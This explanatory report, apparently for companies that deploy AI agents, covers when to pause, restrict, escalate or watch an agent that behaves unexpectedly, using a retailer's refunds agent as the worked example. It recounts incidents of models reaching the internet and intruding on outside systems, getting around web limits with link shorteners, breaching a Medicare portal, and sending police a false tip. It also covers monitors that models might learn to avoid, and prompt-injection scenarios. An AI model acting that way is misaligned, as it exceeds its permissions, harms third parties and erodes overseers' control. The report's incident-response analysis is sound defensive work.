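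The retailer may get little explanation. The alert can include a general category of concern, but that field may be empty, including for customers who have asked OpenAI not to retain their data. OpenAI also says that its alerts are not a complete audit history. A deployer that relies on the provider's records could therefore have very little evidence to investigate after an agent is stopped.

People using ChatGPT can sometimes read the findings and let a paused chat continue. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises them to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether continuing is appropriate. Developers can't resume a stopped conversation through the API, so the retailer needs a way to pass that customer to a person. The block affects only one conversation. If a faulty prompt has changed the agent's behavior everywhere, thousands of other sessions will continue,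 and the retailer has to decide whether to pause them.

### What Anthropic stopped in 2026

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it began searching old transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet during tests. Anthropic says it had found suspicious transcripts by then but didn't identify the three real intrusions until the next day. If it had waited for the revised explanation it published in September, the tests would have kept running for another seven weeks.

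Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reports that the company then briefly paused its own cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and those run by outside partners. It also paused for several weeks the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses in training gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated computers on which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

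During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that recognises unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For irreversible actions, this is safer than OpenAI's asynchronous check, though it can only block what it recognises. Anthropic built a modified version for training, because a model that loses rewards whenever the classifier catches it might learn to avoid the classifier.

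The company also searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. In the tests that used its sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside systems. It found that models had exploited several faulty settings, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

By August 31, Anthropic had restarted internal and external cybersecurity evaluations and most of the training. Some high-risk training environments remained paused until people could review them, and others until the classifier was improved. The company had narrowed the pause as it learned more, but some work stayed paused for over a month.

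In an earlier pause with a different scope, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 while it rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and put them back only after fixing them. The retailer could similarly freeze new releases while it investigates an anomaly. Customers would barely notice, and the engineers wouldn't have to separate the anomaly from the effects of new updates.

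In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models submitting a sensitive form on a real website, running commands on a server through a software flaw, and getting around restrictions on data. The company judged these cases much less severe than the July intrusions and said they had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports the suspension.

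This resembles restricted mode, since evaluations can continue without the live web. It also makes sense because some models had used link-shortening services to get around the limits on their web tool, and they might have gotten around another limit too. However, it makes the tests less realistic, because an agent that will use the internet at work may behave differently without it.

Anthropic's pauses show that a company can stop important work before it understands the cause of an anomaly, then reopen it in stages. They are only partly a model for the retailer, because no customer is waiting for the result of a cybersecurity evaluation, while stopping a refunds agent leaves several hundred customers unhappy within an hour.

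### The cost of false alarms

The retailer expects about one false alarm a week. If each one leads to a four-hour full pause at $1,500 an hour, the policy costs $6,000 a week, or $312,000 a year, without preventing any harm. Four hours in restricted mode would cost $1,600, and pausing only gift returns at their peak would cost about $870.

Real alarms have to justify that expense. The earlier estimate of $2,720 an hour was for an anomaly that the retailer knew was real. If only some alarms are real, the average harm is lower, and a full pause pays for itself only when

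share of real alarms > 1,500 / 2,720 ≈ 55%

With one false alarm a week, the retailer would need more than one real anomaly a week to reach that. This is very unlikely, and a retailer with that many would need a different agent. Restricted mode is worthwhile when more than about 15% of alarms are real, or roughly one real anomaly every five or six weeks. So with these figures, an automatic full pause for every unusual count is a bad policy. A full pause makes more sense for forbidden acts such as bulk exports, where a real alarm means far more harm.

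Even $1,500 an hour may be too low, because that figure applies only if the retailer has people ready to take over. If a refund takes a person six minutes, 417 sessions an hour would require about 42 people. Few retailers have 42 trained people free on a Friday night. If no one takes over, a four-hour pause leaves a backlog of about 1,670 customers.

A fallback service can reduce that backlog. Ordinary software could pay small refunds when the customer and order number match, and collect the details of everything else for staff to handle later. The fallback shouldn't use the same model, prompt or search tool as the paused agent, or it might have the same fault. The retailer also needs to test it at full load, because it will be of little use if it fails when many customers need it.

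Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore real ones. If the retailer has 52 false alarms and one real anomaly in a year, an employee who dismisses every alarm without reading it will be right 98% of the time. Something similar happened at Anthropic, which found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, leaving those environments in use for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

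This is a particular danger under a rule like OpenAI's, because tired responders can avoid a pause by declaring the alert false. The retailer could require a written reason for every dismissal and have a second person review dismissals of severe alarms. It could also plant occasional test alarms to see whether anyone investigates. Raising the alarm threshold would delay some real alarms, so the retailer should first try making the automatic response less disruptive.

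An attacker might also cause pauses deliberately. *SoK* lists making an agent unavailable and running up its costs among attackers' possible aims. If one suspicious request could pause the retailer's whole fleet for four hours, six well-timed requests would keep it offline all day, at a cost of $36,000. The attacker might need only a customer account and a letter full of obviously malicious instructions.

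The best defence is to make the first pause as narrow as the evidence allows. If one customer sends a suspicious letter, the retailer should stop that session and hold that account's refunds without affecting other customers. If similar letters arrive from dozens of unrelated accounts, the retailer can put the whole fleet into restricted mode, which would cost $9,600 for a full day. It should still pause the fleet if the agent starts exporting customer records, even if a pause is what the attacker wants.

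## Escalating: who must be told and who decides

Someone has to decide whether to stop one session or the whole fleet, and the engineer who gets the alarm may not have the authority to do either. Escalation works only if the deployer has decided beforehand who has that authority.

### The steps of a working escalation

Whoever receives the alarm first gives it a severity level based on how much harm the agent could do before the next decision. The suspected cause shouldn't affect the level. The retailer's engineers would naturally have rated the anomaly as minor because it was 89% likely to be a bug, although most of the expected harm came from the 5% chance of misalignment.

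The retailer could use three levels:

| Level | What the agent could do before the next decision | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Give slow or clumsy answers | Engineer on call | Next working day | It keeps running, with extra logging |
| Serious | Expose some customers' details or pay some wrong refunds | Duty manager | One hour | It stays in restricted mode |
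| Severe | Leak records in bulk, move large sums or break into another company's system | Head of operations | 30 minutes | It stays paused |

For a serious or severe alarm, software restricts or pauses the agent immediately, and the person then decides what happens next.

Ratings based on possible harm tend to creep upwards, because any agent with access to a customer database could in theory leak all of it. To prevent this, the retailer should consider only what the agent can reach with its current permissions. For the refunds agent in restricted mode, 38 needless lookups a day would count as serious. If an engineer finds that the restriction doesn't work, the rating goes up to severe.

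Each level needs a named person who may stop the agent without asking anyone else, plus a deputy. Their spending limits have to cover the cost of a pause. A full pause costs $1,500 an hour, so a manager who can spend only $5,000 without approval would need permission after three hours and 20 minutes. It also helps if the person deciding doesn't have a bonus that depends on refund times.

Suppose the retailer has three people on its call list, and each answers within ten minutes 80% of the time. If their chances of answering are independent, all three will miss 0.8% of alarms, or about one every two and a half years at one alarm a week. They probably aren't independent, since all three could be at the same company party. So the default when nobody answers matters more than the length of the list. A message left unread over a 63-hour weekend would cost an expected $171,000 or so with the agent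 unrestricted, and about $34,000 in restricted mode.

The person deciding also needs a short report of what the team knows, what it doesn't know and what it has already done. The retailer's might read:

> Over the last three days the refunds agent opened 103 customer records that it didn't need for refunds. About 60 would be normal. We don't know the cause, or whether anyone outside the company has seen the details. The agent has been in restricted mode since 2:10 p.m., and we have copied the logs, prompt and tool settings. Please decide by 3:10 p.m. whether to pause gift returns as well.

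The report leaves out the engineers' favorite theory because if it opened with "probably the search filter", the manager would read everything after it as details about a bug. A manager who wants to know the likely cause should get the probabilities for all four possible causes.

### Why an unexplained anomaly can end up with nobody

A large deployer may have three teams that could take the case, but each has a good reason to pass it on, and all three could close their tickets. Reliability engineers look for errors and slow responses, and the needless lookups cause neither. The security team looks for intruders, but the agent used its own valid credentials. The AI safety team, if there is one, looks for models that deceive or disobey, and an agent that opens an unneeded record looks like a software fault.

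OpenAI faced a version of this problem in 2026, when outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by its agents on a German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had been dormant, with about 20 edits in the previous decade. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company handled the Hugging Face intrusion under a traditional security procedure but thought the wiki posts looked like a research finding. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the posts only after the researchers published their report.

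The Next Web acknowledges that the two cases differed, since the Hugging Face intrusion had security consequences for a third party. But someone has to make that distinction before the facts are known, and a team that thinks it has a research finding has little reason to hurry.

An anomaly can also involve several companies, none of which can see the whole cause. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes an invented scenario in which a warehouse line malfunctions at night and ships goods without authorization. Company A blames unexpected commands, while Company B reports that everything was operating normally. Both could be right, because the commands came from Company C's agent, which had read a malicious instruction in an outside report. Nobody finds this out, and the managers go back to manual work.

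The simplest remedy is to give every unexplained anomaly one owner from the start. The owner needn't belong to the right team, since nobody knows yet which team that is. They can ask other teams to run tests, but they keep the case until someone else accepts it in writing. A team that rules out a cause in its area should say what it checked. If it reports only that it found no suspicious logins, the owner still knows very little about whether a customer's letter hijacked the agent.

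### How people handle flags

The person who reads an alarm can still dismiss it wrongly, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did with flags on training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on. Anthropic says its review system was already under strain by spring 2026. The company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to rule on the flagged ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many flags were wrongly dismissed, so it's hard to tell how common these mistakes were. It suspects that imperfections in its quality control may have contributed to that summer's incidents.

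A retailer could easily overload its reviewers in the same way. The AI monitor in the earlier example raises about 134 flags on a day with 38 needless lookups, and 100 of those flags are false. At five minutes per flag, one person would need about 11 hours to read them all. A reviewer with an eight-hour day has to leave some unread or read faster. Because three quarters of the flags are false, the easiest choice for a hurried reviewer is to mark a flag as a false positive.

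The retailer can measure this by having a second person reread 20 randomly chosen dismissals a week. If 5% of the first reviewer's dismissals are wrong, one week's check has a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake, and four weeks' checks have a 98% chance. If a monitor raises more flags than the staff can read, the deployer needs to either add reviewers or have the monitor check for fewer things.

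People also notice things that monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. At the retailer, a call center worker might hear a customer ask how the company knew her sister's address. That worker has no access to the telemetry and may never have heard of the team that runs the agent, so the retailer has to give them a simple way to report what they heard.

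Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation and healthcare. They cite emergency room research in which healthcare staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers found others.

They also warn that systems built for learning often need the opposite design from systems built for accountability, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer a report. The retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale. The engineer who released a hurried update may be the first to suspect that it caused the anomaly, and will speak up sooner if doing so doesn't start a disciplinary case.

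### What published plans cover

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarizes the company's internal plan for AI safety incidents. OpenAI may learn of a potential incident through automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator, the press or a review of activity. The plan sets out how to decide whether it counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify.

A deployer could copy that list of channels, but the published account of incident response doesn't specify who can stop a system, how soon they must decide or what the default is if nobody answers. OpenAI also has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, so somebody may have to choose between the plans before knowing whether an unexplained anomaly was an attack.

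The Japanese guide addresses heads of AI, heads of security and specialist response teams together, which should make it harder for one group to assume that another is handling the incident. It rates a system on observability and controllability. Observability is how well people can understand the AI's state, the basis for its decisions and the flow of data, and controllability is whether they can halt or change its behavior. A retailer using a closed model has good controllability but limited observability, and the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that organizations in this position end up shutting down too much because they can't get the information they need to find the cause.

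The retailer can turn this into a contact list by writing down, for each component, who can inspect it and who can stop it. Its own engineers can do both for the customer search tool. Only the provider can inspect the model, but the retailer can stop sending it requests. A component that nobody can stop shouldn't be part of a live agent.

In another of the guide's scenarios, a hidden instruction in a help page makes a call center's AI tell everyone that all returns are free. The companies that supplied the model find nothing wrong, and the operator shuts the service down. In the improved version, telemetry detects the edited page and the system switches to a safe set of answers without interrupting the service. These outcomes are hypothetical, and the guide is meant as a reference for building a response system, not as a list of best practices.

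The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, released an AI incident response framework in late 2025. It adapts the usual cybersecurity response cycle to AI and includes playbooks for particular attacks, such as prompt injection. The playbooks are useful to a security team that recognizes the problem, but they help less with an unexplained anomaly, because the team has to guess the cause before it can choose one.

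### What to ask the provider

The retailer should contact its provider on the first day, because the provider has the only copy of some of the evidence and may delete it on a schedule.

It should start by asking what changed in the model, its default settings, the safety filters or the machines that serve it between the day with 20 needless lookups and the day with 31. Asking whether the model is broken is less useful, because a support worker who sees no outage can truthfully say no even if a setting has changed. For example, the model was still running when Anthropic lowered a default reasoning setting in 2026.

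The retailer should also ask whether the provider's other customers have reported something similar. If several saw a jump at the same hour, the cause is probably on the provider's side, which the retailer would find hard to establish alone. A lack of reports is weaker evidence, since other customers may not count needless lookups.

Next, the retailer should find out whether it was using a pinned version, a dated release of the model that the provider promises not to change. If it was, a new model is an unlikely cause, but the serving infrastructure could still have changed, as it did in Anthropic's 2025 bugs. If it wasn't, the retailer needs to know which version handled the flagged sessions and whether the previous one is still available.

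Finally, the retailer should ask the provider to preserve its logs of those sessions. Ezell and colleagues recommend that both developers and deployers keep the information an investigator would need and hand it over on request. If a customer has asked its provider not to retain data, the provider may have nothing to preserve.

In return, the retailer should send the provider the request and response IDs, exact times with the time zone, the settings it used and a few examples with customers' details removed. It should also say that it doesn't know the cause, because if it reports "a prompt injection attack", the provider may send the case to a team that looks only for attackers.

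A deployer can miss warnings from its provider. OpenAI's misalignment alerts contain only a reference number, and the deployer's software has to fetch the details using a key with the right permission. The deployer must also subscribe separately for each project, so a retailer that set up alerts for its shopping assistant but forgot its refunds agent would receive none about the refunds agent. Someone also has to be responsible for reading the alerts and comparing what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

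None of this should hold up the retailer's own decision. The agent should stay in restricted mode, or paused, while the provider looks.

### Legal duties that begin before the cause is known

Some legal deadlines start when a company learns of harm, even if it cannot yet explain the cause. The most relevant one for a refunds agent is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A company must notify the data protection authority of a personal-data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected.

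The notice describes the breach, roughly how many people it affects, the likely consequences and the company's response. The company can send these details in stages, so it doesn't need to finish its investigation first. Weekends count, so if the retailer confirms a breach at 6 p.m. on Friday, the notice is due by 6 p.m. on Monday. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only for high-risk breaches, but a deployer should plan on 72 hours unless its lawyers confirm that the change has taken effect. American states have their own breach laws, and many set deadlines of 30 or 60 days.

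A needless lookup is clearly a breach if the agent emailed one customer's address to another, but if the agent only opened the record, lawyers could disagree about whether this was unauthorized access. The retailer should ask its lawyer on the first day and record when it learned each fact, because the start of the 72 hours depends on those times.

Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act goes further, since it can require a deployer to suspend the system. It covers only high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, so it wouldn't normally cover a refunds agent. If a deployer has reason to think that using such a system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. This duty applies even if the deployer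 doesn't know why the system is dangerous.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting rules for providers apply to the deployer. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines under those rules as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents.

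The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so Article 26(5) doesn't bind deployers yet.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the large developers that train the most advanced models, so an ordinary deployer, such as a retailer that buys access to a model, has no reporting duty under either law. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident.

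The retailer also shouldn't count on these laws to warn it about its provider's problems. The definition covers extreme events, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed by then would not cover events like OpenAI's wiki posts. Model providers that signed the EU's code of practice have stricter deadlines. The Next Web reports that they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it.

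### Two late notices

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament.

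A month later, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the homicide investigators.

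| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | June 19 | July 18 |
| The company found out | By August 12 | September 28 |
| The company sent a notice | September 10 | October 7 |
| Time to find out | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
| Time from finding out to notice | At least 29 days | 9 days |

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", but nearly 90% of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A better escalation procedure could have saved nine days at most. Anthropic could have avoided the other 72 only by checking what the model was submitting while it ran.

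Escalation was a much bigger part of the problem at OpenAI. The company recorded the Medicare breach internally by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and then took about four more weeks to tell the Australian government. Its email was a good short report. OpenAI described how the model had made the server carry out instructions, listed what the model had read and created, said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing. OpenAI didn't need to know why the agent had done it to write any of this, so it could have sent much the same email in August, unless it established those facts only in September.

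The email also went to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't notice it for almost 36 hours, half the time European law allows for reporting a personal-data breach. The agency's staff confirmed the vulnerability on the fifth day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's response, but the government was responsible for some of the delay.

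A deployer can avoid this by finding the right contact in advance and phoning as well as writing. It should keep the notice open as a task until a person at the other end confirms receiving it.

### How early to say something

On September 16, six days after the Medicare email, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six new reports of troubling behavior. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, the framework includes cases where models acted without authorization, coordinated with other models or evaded oversight.

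*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the company's process for disclosing safety incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally ones that involve third parties, will take longer. The company may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can go to senior leadership.

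A deployer could usefully copy the right to flag, the early notice and the way to escalate past a manager who says no. The timetable is less useful because its slowest track is for cases involving third parties, who may need to protect themselves. The Medicare breach would probably have been on that track. The delay is acceptable if OpenAI privately warns the third party long before publishing, which it didn't do in the Medicare case. Fried and Sabin also note that security and legal obligations can delay the details, and the framework is voluntary. One of the six cases dated from the previous October.

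In July, Anthropic could have published the dates, the number of incidents and the fact that the models had reached real systems, and left the question of misalignment open. The main argument for waiting is that early explanations are often wrong, as Anthropic's first account of the July intrusions was, but these facts did not depend on the explanation. Albanese similarly shared a provisional finding in his first statement on Medicare, saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports.

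Warning people has drawbacks, even if the warning leaves out the cause. If every alarm triggered a warning and one false alarm occurred each week, customers would soon stop reading the warnings, so an alarm alone shouldn't trigger one. Suppose warning everyone whose record the agent opened needlessly in those three days costs $3,000 in staff time and lost goodwill, and would prevent $20,000 of fraud if their details had leaked. The warning is worth sending once the probability of a leak is above 15%. The legal duties apply regardless.

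A public announcement can also help an attacker by revealing that the retailer has noticed or by exposing a weakness that still works. The retailer can avoid most of this by telling people in stages. It can tell the provider and the authorities on the first day, affected customers as soon as there is a real chance that their details leaked, and the public after it has fixed the weakness. Each message should say when the next update will come, so that nobody feels pressed to guess at the cause in the meantime.

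## Keeping the agent running under closer watch

The decision-maker can leave the agent running while collecting more evidence. This is the least disruptive policy if the anomaly turns out to be harmless. It is also easy to do badly, because an agent that is being watched looks the same as one that everyone has forgotten about.

Keeping an agent running under closer watch is defensible if the possible harm is small, reversible and capped, if new data will help tell the possible causes apart, and if someone is assigned to review that data. The harm from the unrestricted refunds agent is not capped, because the agent can send payments and read the whole customer database. The retailer should therefore put it in restricted mode before watching it further.

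The restriction also hides the anomaly, because the lookup tool now blocks the needless lookups, so the tool should log every lookup it blocks. The retailer can then count the sessions in which the agent tried to open a record it didn't need, and compare that number with the old 20. It should count sessions rather than attempts, because the agent may retry several times after being blocked. An attacker who notices the blocks may pause, so a falling count is weak evidence that an attack is over.

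The requirement about data often rules out further watching. The retailer would learn almost nothing from another week at 38 sessions a day, because either a broken filter or a misaligned model could produce that number. Waiting is useful when the possible causes would produce different results, for instance because the gift season is about to end or the engineers have just repaired something.

### What to write down before the watch starts

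Suppose the engineers have found a broken search filter and repaired it. As in the earlier example, the filter may have caused only 12 of the 18 extra lookups, with an attacker behind the other six. If the filter was the whole problem, the count should return to about 20 sessions a day, and if it wasn't, to about 26. The retailer could plan the watch like this:

| Part | What the retailer writes down |
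|---|---|
| Question | Did the broken filter cause the whole rise? |
| Extra logging | The full text of every session with a refused lookup, including what the search tool returned just before |
| Who looks | A named engineer reads those sessions every morning, and a named deputy covers absences |
| Loss limit | Pause at once if a customer's details reach a stranger, or if staff reject more than ten of the agent's payments in a day |
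| Deadline | Ten days, after which software pauses the agent unless someone has decided otherwise |
| Stopping rule | If the ten-day total is 229 or more, escalate the case as a possible attack; if it is lower, close it |

Reading the sessions would take about two hours a day at five minutes each. The cut-off of 229 is roughly halfway between the 200 sessions expected if the filter was the only cause and the 260 expected if it wasn't. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the cut-off has a 2% to 3% chance of giving the wrong answer in either case.

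The engineers should choose the rule for closing the case before they see any data. Suppose they instead check every morning and close the case on the first day the count is back to 20 or below. If the attacker is still active and the count averages 26, it has a 14% chance of being that low on any single day. Over ten days, the engineers would have a 78% chance of closing the case by mistake. The cumulative sum described earlier allows daily checks without this problem, as long as the engineers choose its threshold in advance.

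Ten days may be too long, because the retailer's earlier limit on the chance of a $4 million leak allowed only 40 hours in restricted mode. Watching for all 240 hours at the same 5% chance of misalignment would require restricted mode to leave less than 1% of the risk, instead of 5%. A database cap on how many records the agent can read in an hour could help. If the retailer can't get the risk that low, it has to settle for a question it can answer with a day or so of data. One day's count is usually enough to distinguish 20 from 38, but not 20 from 26.

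Restricted mode should have an end date too, or it may become permanent without anyone choosing it. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) suggests considering how long each containment measure will last. Its examples include an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours and a temporary one they remove within two weeks.

### The case for observing an intruder

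Security teams have long argued about whether to remove an intruder immediately or watch first. A team that acts at once may close one way in and leave others open, and the intruder then knows they've been noticed. NIST warns that responders who don't look for signs of compromise beyond the known targets may underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere. It advises them to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly.

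The argument against watching a compromised agent is that the attacker can keep working in the meantime. NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which has since been replaced, called delayed containment dangerous because the attacker could gain more access or compromise other systems. It allowed responders to redirect an attacker to a sandbox and study them there, after consulting the legal department, but ruled out any other way of monitoring the attacker. It also warned that an organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the attacker uses the compromised system to attack someone else.

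The 2025 revision still warns of the danger and advises consulting lawyers first. Its passage on sandboxes no longer contains the flat ban on other methods or the sentence about liability, but the legal risk remains. The revision also notes that signs of an incident may be more obvious later in an attack, when the damage may be much greater.

Disconnecting a machine can itself cause damage. The 2012 guide describes a malicious program that regularly contacts another computer and destroys the data on its own machine when it can no longer get through. This justifies checking what a program will do when it loses its connection before disconnecting it, but that takes much less time than watching an intruder for a week.

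How much of this applies to an agent depends on the cause. If a customer is attacking the refunds agent through planted instructions, the retailer can route that account's sessions to a copy of the agent with invented customer records and a payment tool that sends no money. This is close to NIST's sandbox. But the suspect may be an honest customer who wrote a strangely worded letter, and the copy would then confirm a refund that was never issued. The retailer should consult its lawyers about that risk before trying this.

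The retailer has less reason to watch the agent live if the agent itself is the source of the anomaly. A defender has only one chance to observe a human intruder, but the retailer can pause the agent and replay its saved sessions in a sandbox. It also doesn't need to hide its suspicions from a broken filter. A misaligned model is harder to test this way because it might behave differently if it recognizes the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking a real company while writing that everything was simulated, so a model given obviously invented customers might behave worse than it would in deployment, or better if it suspects a test.

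NIST's old warning about liability concerns a compromise the organisation knows about. Watching is easier to defend while the retailer has only a suspicion. Its stopping rule should therefore end the watch on live customer data as soon as the evidence confirms an attack, even if the engineers want to see what the attacker does next.

### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

Anthropic took weeks to find the three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The company first saw complaints in early August but couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

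| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | A routing bug starts to affect 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 |
| August 25 | A misconfiguration starts to corrupt some answers |
| August 26 | New code for choosing words exposes a compiler bug |
| August 29 | A load-balancing change sends more requests to the wrong servers |
| August 31 | The routing bug affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
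| September 2 | Anthropic reverses the misconfiguration |
| September 4 | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and removes the new code from Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| September 12 | Anthropic removes the new code from Claude Opus 3 |
| September 16 | The routing fix has reached Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud |

The routing bug sent ordinary requests to servers set up for a much larger context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. A user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users got one poor answer after another while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

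The effect also depended on where customers bought access. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google Cloud's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. If three retailers had run identical refunds agents, each making 10,000 requests a day, the one buying directly from Anthropic would have had about 80 misrouted requests a day in mid-August, and the one on Bedrock at most 18. The one on Vertex AI, where the problem began only in late August, would have had fewer than one every 25 days. If the retailers had compared results, they could reasonably have concluded that the first one had broken something itself.

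The misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might include a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected two Opus models for four days and Sonnet 4 for a little over a week.

The compiler bug was the hardest to pin down. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the model's most probable next token was sometimes dropped, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, which caused different parts of the calculation to rank different tokens first. On August 26 they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on which operations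 ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic could not reproduce this bug on Sonnet 4, but removed the new code there too as a precaution. A retailer could easily hide a fault as the 2024 workaround did, for example by adding a line to the prompt that forbids opening a second record. The lookups might stop for months, then return when somebody tidies the prompt and deletes that line.

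The company's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the scores were noisy. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers. They also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent releases. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately suspected that day's routine load-balancing change.

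The public explanation also changed. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, listed two bugs as resolved. Three days later, the company added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of them. The September 17 postmortem, published six weeks after the first bug began, described three bugs.

For most of August, Anthropic was in effect keeping watch, but its watch fell short of the conditions above. The evaluations couldn't distinguish a working system from a broken one, so running them longer wouldn't have helped. Nothing limited the harm either, and an unrelated change made it 20 times as common at its peak. A deployer can reduce the risk of such a change by freezing its own releases during a watch, but it can't control when its provider releases changes.

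### Two later investigations

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on live systems. But at first, neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the Claude Code problems of spring 2026. Three changes caused those problems. Anthropic made them on March 4, March 26 and April 16, and reversed or fixed them on April 7, April 10 and April 20. Each affected a different slice of traffic, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

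Two unrelated experiments made the stored-reasoning bug hard to reproduce inside Anthropic. The April prompt change, which told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the damage it did only when they removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers get. A retailer that tests a refunds agent on a special internal copy can miss problems in the same way.

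OpenAI came much closer to a proper watch in October 2025, when it investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex. Users had been complaining since around the launch of a new model in September, though the company's main metrics and its own use showed no obvious problem. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), OpenAI kept the service running and assigned a small squad to work solely on proposing possible causes and testing them one by one, from Monday to Friday. It also moved all employees to the setup that customers used and improved the feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the hardware that had handled the conversation.

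The squad found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug in how the software constrained the model's output had made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Engineers also reviewed over 100 code changes again, found two extra newline characters in the text sent to the model, and concluded that the newlines made no difference.

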